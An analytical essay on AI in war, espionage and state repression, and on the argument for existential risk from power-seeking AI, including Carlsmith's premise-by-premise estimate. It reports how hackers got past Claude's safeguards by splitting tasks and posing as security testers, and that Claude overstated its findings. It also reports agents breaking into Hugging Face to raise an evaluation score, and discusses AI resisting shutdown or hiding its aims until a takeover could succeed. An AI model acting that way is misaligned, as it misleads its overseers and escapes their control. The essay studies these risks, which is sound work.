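The ship incident killed nobody, but the war in which it happened killed many people, and the American military used AI throughout the war. Journalists had already reported that the military used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. It is hard to say that the raid depended on Claude, because the public reporting does not make clear what Claude did, and American forces seized Manuel Noriega of Panama in 1990 without such a model.

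The military's use of Claude led to a dispute with Anthropic, which would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Hegseth gave Amodei until a Friday to remove the restrictions or lose the contract, and that when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI. President Trump declared that the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Within hours he launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of those tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

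Commanders could not, or would not, remove the technology on the eve of an attack, even though the president had just banned it, which suggests how far the military already relied on it. Anthropic's refusal also had limited effect, because on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask what limits the contracts contain, and complained that the department had given virtually no details (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new suppliers accepted uses that Anthropic rejected.

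AI's clearest contribution in Iran was speed. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Futurism's *Moral Hazard* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets attacked with intelligence that Claude had gathered. Both figures are second-hand, and they don't show how many of those targets would have been on the list without AI. The United States had spent decades planning for a war with Iran, which is enough time to draw up a long list by hand.

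One of the targets was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people. Critics quickly blamed AI, but in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blame humans. CNN's sources, who had heard preliminary findings, said that Central Command created the strike's coordinates from old data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had never updated to show the school. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data.

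These accounts are more compatible than the argument over blame suggests. People failed to update a record, and if the senators' account is right, an AI system then used it. The strike on Minab could clearly have happened without AI. A very similar mistake happened in 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency and the databases meant to catch the mistake were out of date. Three Chinese journalists died, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

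AI could make such strikes more common by speeding up targeting. Suppose that one target file in 500 is badly out of date and nobody catches it. At 100 targets a day, the military hits a wrong building about once every five days. At 1,000 a day, it hits two every day, even though neither the files nor the software has got worse. This assumes that people check each file as carefully as they did at the slower pace, which seems unlikely unless there are ten times as many of them.

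The US military probably has too few skilled people to check the targets that AI helps it pick. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts the interview, and according to its headline, the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. If Shanahan is right, the shortage of skilled people came first, and AI then let the military strike faster than those people could properly supervise. The military has still not published an explanation that would settle how much the software contributed.

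### Weapons that attract attention and uses that don't

In 2024, before either war, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* that people worried about military AI were focusing on the wrong danger. Most discussion of the dangers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, focused on whether they might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, they wrote. Armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, and those uses received much less scrutiny even though civilians' lives depended on them.

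Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that the focus on uplift also shaped the rules. A government that fears a model good enough to design a pathogen will try to identify the most powerful models, for instance by the computing power used to train them, and will worry about companies that publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Neither approach does much about a mediocre model used to choose military targets. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker add that commercial models learn from personal information that nobody can reliably remove, so an adversary might use the same models to find people. Armies that build on commercial models also give attackers new ways to compromise their systems. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

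The events of 2026 support the main part of this argument. The error about a ship's cargo happened because the analyst trusted the chatbot more than its abilities justified. That has nothing to do with uplift, and a rule based on computing power would not have prevented it. It is less clear that attention to biological weapons caused the neglect of targeting. Armies keep targeting secret, which alone might explain why outsiders discussed it less. Both dangers can also be real at once, since a model that makes mistakes about cargo may still help someone build a weapon.

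The worry about adversaries also has some support. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was collecting information on American naval forces. Schuler says Claude helped the user build software that identified and tracked naval positions from public sources. The material included identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, searches for commercial satellite images, and information about military personnel. The user also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and industrial control systems. All this is ordinary intelligence work, and the user seems to have relied on public sources, so the case gives little support to the claim about personal data stored in models.

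### Spies with an AI workforce

States began using chatbots for hacking soon after the tools became popular. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for routine tasks such as translating documents, looking up public information and correcting code. The companies thought the hackers gained little from this.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and carry out long tasks, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them. Anthropic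 estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

Claude's safeguards should have prevented this. The hackers got around them by breaking the job into small, harmless-looking pieces and telling Claude it was working for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through what it found. It also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its work.

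The espionage would almost certainly have happened in some form without AI. By 2015, hackers whom American officials linked to China had taken the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office. Claude saved the 2025 attackers labour. If a team of ten can do the work of fifty, it can attack more targets, or the state can keep its best people for the hardest ones. The low success rate suggests that in 2025 AI increased the number of attempts more than their quality. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 campaign is probably a poor guide to what the same group could do today.

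A weakness of the evidence is that nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, the company whose product the hackers used. Only Anthropic could read the hackers' conversations with Claude, but it did not publish the technical traces that security researchers normally use to check such a claim, and several researchers complained. The misuse is embarrassing for Anthropic, but reporting it can also advertise how much Claude can do. A company can also see only what its own customers do. Hackers who run a freely available model on their own computers leave no such record, so published cases may well overrepresent careless hackers.

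Neither the Chinese campaign nor the Iranian one seems to have led to the kind of escalation the cybersecurity dilemma predicts, at least in public. Companies closed the accounts and warned the victims, and the matter went no further. That is mildly reassuring, but escalation would be more likely if a state found intruders in its nuclear command system during a crisis, and neither campaign involved that.

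### A policeman's diary

Governments also use AI against critics who have fled abroad, though AI played only a modest part in the best-documented case. A Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT as a diary of a covert campaign to intimidate dissidents, which revealed the campaign to OpenAI. OpenAI estimated that it involved hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts (Lyngaas, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*).

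The methods were cruel and mostly old-fashioned. Operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. They forged county court documents to try to get a dissident's social media account taken down. They faked another dissident's death, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. The evidence is better than OpenAI's word alone, because its investigators could match some of the diary to outside events. For example, rumours of that death did spread online in 2023, and a Chinese-language Voice of America article mentioned them at the time.

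Shortly before Sanae Takaichi became prime minister of Japan, the official also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against her, partly by stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but in late October, as Takaichi took office, hashtags attacking her and complaining about the tariffs appeared on a forum for Japanese graphic artists. The refusal made little difference to an organization with other tools and hundreds of staff.

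Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN that the case "clearly demonstrates" that China is actively using AI to improve its information operations. He may be right, since other tools produced much of the network's material and some of them may have been AI. But the ChatGPT use that OpenAI could see was mainly record-keeping. The campaign would have continued without ChatGPT, though the outside world would have known less about it.

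It is also unclear how many people such campaigns persuade. When OpenAI reviewed five covert influence operations in May 2024, it found that its models had not helped any of them reach a substantial real audience. Intimidating the dissidents doesn't require a large audience, because it can work on one frightened person. A foreign police force that impersonates American officials on American soil is also interfering with another state. AI could make such intimidation much cheaper, because a model can write a convincing threat in the victim's language, with details from the victim's life, for almost nothing.

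### Governments treat models as strategic goods

States have begun to control AI models much as they control sensitive military technology. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and knowledge abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. In the same period OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

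For nearly three weeks, one government's decision kept two of the world's best models from everyone who had been using them. Nobody was hurt, and the government may have had good reasons. But a foreign ministry watching this would learn that access to American AI depends on Washington's consent, and might decide to build or buy its own. China had already learned something similar from American limits on chip sales.

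OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography with the help of their models and told the US government. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement on 5 December did not announce a pause. It said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, that the companies had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

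The laboratories' statement is first-hand evidence that the weaknesses exist, while the evidence for the NSA's request is the newspaper's reporting. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who supports careful disclosure, objected to slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. To a rival such as China or Russia, a small team that studies broken codes with the NSA may look like a team that intends to exploit them. The agency might only want time to repair American systems, but its history gives other governments little reason to assume so.

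### Language models in nuclear war games

Several researchers have used simulations with language models to study what might happen if AI systems made or advised on decisions about war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of a model in charge of eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from a list of 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times each in a neutral scenario, one that began with an invasion, and one that began with a cyberattack.

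They scored each action by its severity and added up the scores. All five models escalated at some point, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against one another. GPT-3.5 was the most volatile of the ordinary chatbots. Its average score rose from about 10 to about 26 in the neutral, unprovoked situation. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most alarming behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to be a safe assistant. All these models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

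Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a newer test in 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In *AI Arms and Influence*, two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Before each move, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose separately what to announce and what to do, so it could bluff. Payne ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. No model ever surrendered or met its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the violence.

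The 95% figure comes from 20 of 21 games, so the true rate for this set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. Even 76% is very high, but the set-up matters more than the sample size. Payne included accidents that made an action more violent than the model had intended, and these occurred in most of the games. Some games also had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it knew that time was running out.

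The games are weak evidence about governments. Nuclear powers have faced one another in many crises, from Cuba in 1962 to the fighting between India and Pakistan, and none has fired a nuclear weapon at another. A simulation in which almost every crisis turns nuclear clearly leaves out something that restrains real leaders, and fear of death is an obvious candidate. The models had no cities to lose and may well have treated the crisis as fiction. Crises in novels and war games tend to escalate because readers and players find that more interesting. The models also played alone, while a president has advisers who argue and officers who may hesitate. AI Frontiers also pointed out that governments are unlikely to let AI order a launch.

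A comparison with human players avoids some of these problems, since people in a war game also know that nobody will die. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 200 national security experts and to language models that simulated teams of such experts. The experts and the models agreed considerably, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably. This suggests that some of the escalation in such studies comes from the game itself and the rest comes from the models.

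The more realistic danger comes from using models for advice. An officer in a hurry might ask a model for options, as the analyst asked about the ship, and pass on the answer in a format that makes it look credible. A model may behave differently when it advises a leader than when it plays one in a game, so Payne's 95% is not the chance that it would recommend a nuclear strike. The officer would still want to know that none of these models chose to back down in 21 games.

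## Why do some hold that the worst danger comes from capabilities not yet reached?

People have kept the ability to stop whatever harm AI has done between states. Officers called off the boarding of the Chinese ship, and Anthropic could close the accounts of the hackers who used Claude. People who hold the capability view worry about systems that nobody could stop. They argue that AI will surpass people in the abilities that bring power, and that some systems will have goals nobody intended or will serve people who want a catastrophe. Many goals would give such a system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. If safeguards then fail even once, the result may be permanent.

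Bostrom made this argument famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defended a version of it in *Human Compatible* in 2019. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set it out more formally in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. His estimate covers only the risk that misaligned systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

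### Will AI surpass people where it matters?

Russell calls the basic worry the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, apparently because people are more intelligent. If people build something more intelligent than themselves, they might end up in the gorillas' position. Carlsmith finds such comparisons suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Gorillas also had no say in human evolution, whereas people choose how to build and train AI.

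Physical limits are a better reason to expect AI to surpass people. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles in that time, roughly ten million times faster. It would be a strange coincidence if human ability were the maximum possible, though none of this shows that a machine will think well.

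In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue from the history of automation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. They write that programs for the board game Go went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go is a favourable case, though, because its rules are fixed and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A system can't practise that way to learn how a government will react to a threat.

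The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a similar objection in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he calls most scenarios of AI doom preposterous. He argues that they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that keeps rising until a machine knows everything. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

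Scott Alexander, the blogger and psychiatrist to whom Pinker wrote, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that the argument needs only an everyday idea of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just below human level. He also recalls that in 2022 he and Pinker disagreed about whether larger models would learn to solve problems like adding one trophy to two, which Pinker doubted. GPT-4 could do it easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

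Alexander is right about the trend, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A brilliant system would have to build a laboratory and wait for the results. Carlsmith accepts this and notes that a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. The delay matters a lot if a system needs new technology to gain power, but much less if existing computers and weapons are enough.

### Does capability bring power by itself?

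Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to have large effects but doubt that it will escape human control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species that acts on its own. They argue that people and institutions adopt a technology gradually and can correct it as they go. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their plants around the motors.

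Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, if AI designs many promising drugs, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to speed them up. The three regard alignment as one defence among several and want more work on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

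This is a strong reply to people who expect AI to cure nearly every disease within a few years, but a weaker one to people who fear a catastrophe. Institutions slow AI down only if they are careful with it, and the Pentagon has hurried to adopt it. A misaligned system might also harm institutions that never adopted it, as when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that they are wrong. Their argument would fail if a system could do catastrophic damage with the access people had given it and any more it could steal. Resilience would reduce that damage, so it is worth having even if they are too optimistic about control.

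Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 people will be able to build systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, military strategy or persuasion. He gives this a 65% chance. His second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, and he gives this an 80% chance if the first is true. His main doubt about the incentives is that collections of specialized tools might do the same work without any of them planning or understanding power.

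### Where would bad goals come from?

Franzen hoped that an AI able to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing, without ever concluding that it should try to win. Carlsmith also refers readers to a similar discussion by Russell.

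The thesis shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. So anyone who expects a catastrophe needs a further reason to think bad goals will arise.

Carlsmith finds a reason for concern in the way companies train AI. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, but they don't directly choose or understand the goals that result. If they penalize a system for lying, it may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid lies they would detect. Either way, it would pass the same test. Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence is very likely to have the wrong goals. Carlsmith is less sure. He gives 40% to his third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive enough to use. He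 thinks that training strongly against visible misbehaviour may help a great deal, and that companies will have legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei took a position between the doomers and the people who dismiss them. He criticized some of the doomers for a quasi-religious tone and for assuming that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers find models to be much more psychologically complicated than that, and that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text written by people that they learn from.

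Amodei did not conclude that AI models are safe. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or reason its way to a moral view that justifies killing people. Seeking power might also be part of its personality. He dismissed the idea that an AI could not take over even if it tried, since he expects AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He favoured limited, well-targeted rules at first, and stronger measures if the evidence of danger grew.

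Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, objected that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence that wants a hundred things has as much use for the resources people live on as one that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky is right that having many goals does not by itself protect people. But the outcome could be quite different if one of those goals is for people to flourish, which a model with humanlike motives might want. Current models fit Amodei's description better than they fit the picture of an AI that wants only paperclips. It is uncertain whether his description will hold for systems far more capable than people, and his own company has no proven way to ensure that it does.

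An AI system could also be dangerous by doing what a malicious user asks. Amodei worries especially about biological weapons. Making one that could start a pandemic takes rare skills, and AI could supply them to someone who wants to kill but lacks them. One reply is that such people are few and mostly incompetent. That is reassuring today, but AI could make them more competent. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out misuse, so it does not cover all the existential risk from AI.

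### Why might different goals lead to the same behaviour?

AI systems with very different goals may still need the same means to achieve them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. In Russell's example, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it has been switched off, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

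Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other dangerous technologies because a misaligned system might actively work against the people trying to contain it, and might plan better than they do. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread.

Other considerations can outweigh a reason to seek power, however. A robot that only wants to deliver one cup of coffee by noon would gain almost nothing by taking over a power station, and the attempt would probably delay the delivery. A system with large, long-term goals and a good chance of success has a much stronger reason to seek power. Instrumental convergence is therefore more worrying for an AI that runs a company for ten years than for one that answers a question and stops.

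*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) makes the more basic objection that people have defined the idea too vaguely for it to predict much. Arepo, a pseudonymous writer who claims no expertise in the field, argues that even on the best interpretation he or she can find, the idea predicts the behaviour of AI systems poorly. Arepo also places it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, few of which came true.

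In the Hugging Face incident, the agents broke in to get a better result on an evaluation, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. But they don't seem to have tried to preserve themselves or gain lasting control. The incident therefore supports a modest version of the idea, in which capable agents sometimes take access they were not given because it is useful, while the fear of a takeover depends on a much stronger version.

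The incident also suggests that threats may not restrain AI systems the way they restrain states. Gunitsky argues that nuclear deterrence works because each country has cities and people to lose. A misaligned AI has neither. People can threaten to switch it off, but the threat only works if the AI expects the punishment and values its own survival. An agent that can copy itself to another server may have little to fear.

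Gunitsky thinks a government's relationship with its army is a better comparison. A government needs an army strong enough to fight, and an army that strong could overthrow it. Dictators who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones and stop units from sharing information, which makes the army safer for them and worse at war. Developers face a similar choice when they restrict what an AI system can do. A company or a country in a race will be tempted to loosen the restrictions.

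### How many failures would it take?

With enough AI systems and enough time, some safeguard will almost certainly fail. Suppose each company has a 2% chance every year of releasing a system that seeks power in ways nobody intended. One company then has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 30 years. With ten companies, if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does so in that time is 99.8%.

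People can easily infer too much from the calculation. Companies learn from one another's failures, so the 2% should fall over time. Most failures would also involve systems too weak to do lasting damage. A catastrophe requires a failure in a system that people can no longer contain, which is far less likely than a failure of some kind.

Carlsmith allows for this by separating serious damage from catastrophe. His fourth premise is that misaligned systems will together do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gives this a 65% chance if the earlier premises are true. The fifth is that the damage will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and he gives that only a 40% chance. To go that far, a system would need to get money, computers and human help while people, perhaps helped by well-aligned AI, tried to stop it.

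### Why might a safe record be misleading?

If this danger appears only above a certain level of capability, we could learn little about it from the harms AI has done so far. An AI system with long-term goals might behave well as long as it expected an attempt to seize control to fail. Suppose it values its situation at 50 if it behaves, at 100 if it seizes control, and at 0 if it tries and fails. It will behave as long as its chance of success is below 50%. If four successive models with the same goals have chances of 1%, 10%, 25% and 45%, all four behave perfectly. A fifth model with those goals and a 55% chance tries to seize control, and nobody could have predicted the attempt from the record of the first four.

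The example assumes that a system can judge its chances accurately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related precondition, that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Weaker systems will often misjudge their chances, try too early and get caught, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots and hopes they come early, while still easy to contain. He expects fewer of them as systems become more capable, even if alignment doesn't improve, because a better planner can predict which behaviour people will notice. Developers might then mistake a system's caution for good intentions.

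AI that improves AI could create a different kind of threshold. If each improvement makes possible another 0.9 times as large, the improvements shrink toward zero and their total approaches ten times the first. If each is 1.1 times as large as the last, they keep growing until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips. After three steps, the totals are 2.7 and 3.3 times the first improvement, so it would be hard to tell early on which process was under way. Carlsmith warns that anyone who expects such runaway growth has to justify that expectation, and his own argument doesn't rely on it.

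The false report about the Chinese ship could have happened with software that had no goals. A count of such mistakes can show how careless armies are, but not what a much more capable system would try to do. However, under the threshold argument, bad behaviour is a warning and good behaviour may be a disguise, so no record of behaviour can count against the danger. People who rely on the argument should therefore say roughly where they think the threshold lies and what they expect to see before AI reaches it.

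### Is permanent defeat purely hypothetical?

In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but very unlikely, and that for now the threat is purely hypothetical. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment, and that current AI does none of these on its own. AI also depends on people to mine its metals and run its power stations, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve people.

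Richards and colleagues note that plants may have caused a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere, and that many of the animals that died were probably more intelligent than plants. They use the case to show that intelligence doesn't decide who survives. But the case also gives reason for concern, because it shows that one form of life can destroy others without competing with them or intending them harm.

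The dependence on people is a more serious obstacle, and people who write extinction scenarios take it into account. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligence first covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and releases biological weapons only once people are in its way. Pinker finds this absurd, and as a detailed forecast it deserves some scepticism. But it addresses the dependence on people, which would delay an attack without ruling one out. A system could also take control from people while still depending on them, as farmers depend on the cattle they control.

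Richards and colleagues think full automation is a long way off, and that every big step towards it will be a checkpoint at which people can intervene. But people can be slow to intervene, as they have been with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Carlsmith, who gives these dates, notes that emissions are still a problem. He also notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, and that people have so far refrained from cloning one another. So checkpoints can work, but people are more likely to use them after a frightening accident than in response to a scientific calculation.

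The same essay compares the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The comparison fits anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but if the loss is finite, how much it should count depends on its probability. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an average loss of 400 million lives. At one in a billion, the average loss is eight lives, and no government should reorganize itself to prevent that. Richards and colleagues are right that probability matters, but Carlsmith's estimate is far too high for the comparison to apply.

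He gives a 95% probability to his last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. He allows a small chance that the systems in charge would create a good future anyway.

### What are the percentages worth?

Carlsmith estimates each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The last two columns of the table change one premise at a time, with the others held fixed.

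| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Result if this premise were certain | Result if it were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| 4. Misaligned systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
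| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

The estimate could rise most through changes to the third and fifth premises. Someone who thinks alignment will be hard and gives the third premise a probability of 80% gets an estimate of about 10%. Someone who thinks recent progress has settled the first two premises, and agrees with Carlsmith about the rest, gets almost the same figure. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. His results ranged from about 1% with low values for all the premises to about 40% with high values.

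Multiplying many premises can also make the estimate too low. A cautious person who never gives a premise more than 90% will get at most 53% from six premises and 35% from ten, even if both lists describe the same events. People may also forget that if alignment is hard enough to make the third premise true, the next two become more likely. And a catastrophe could happen in a way the list leaves out, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

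Critics of "P(doom)", the popular name for such estimates, object to using numbers at all. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the estimates as a way to avoid thinking about a complicated question by making up a number. Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30%. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Carlsmith comes close to agreeing when he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

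Gunitsky criticized the figures for an "illusion of precision" but still accepts them as statements of personal confidence. Carlsmith defends them on similar grounds. Two people can agree that a risk is "significant" when one means 1% and the other means 50%, and stating numbers would reveal the disagreement. Breaking the numbers into premises helps more, because it shows whether they disagree about how hard alignment is or about whether people could recover from a failure.

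In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is good evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products. But even a survey this large is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, as weather forecasters have for rain.

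Whether the chance is 1% or 40%, it is large enough to justify alignment research and outside inspections of AI companies, so the imprecision hardly matters for those decisions. It matters a great deal when deciding whether to stop building frontier models. At 40% almost nobody would want to continue, while at 1% many people would accept the risk to get new medicines or keep up with a rival state.

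## How close are those capabilities?

Carlsmith considered dangerous systems that people might build by 2070, but some forecasters now expect AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. To judge such dates, it helps to separate what AI systems can do, what they tend to do, and what harm they have done. For example, a bank that has lost nothing to an AI model can't tell from that record whether the model could break in but almost never tries, or tries constantly and fails. People usually cite the lack of harm to argue that the danger is hypothetical and test scores to argue that it is imminent.

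### What can the best models do?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI says the index is meant for comparing models over periods long enough for the best ones to get nearly full marks on any one test. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within days Epoch AI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. A year earlier Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154.

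The scale has no natural unit, so a model at 174 isn't 13% more capable than one at 154. The index is more useful for measuring pace. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in about April 2024. Around then, companies were starting to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The 20-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.2 is only weak evidence of further acceleration, because Gemini's score has a margin of error of several points.

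METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours.

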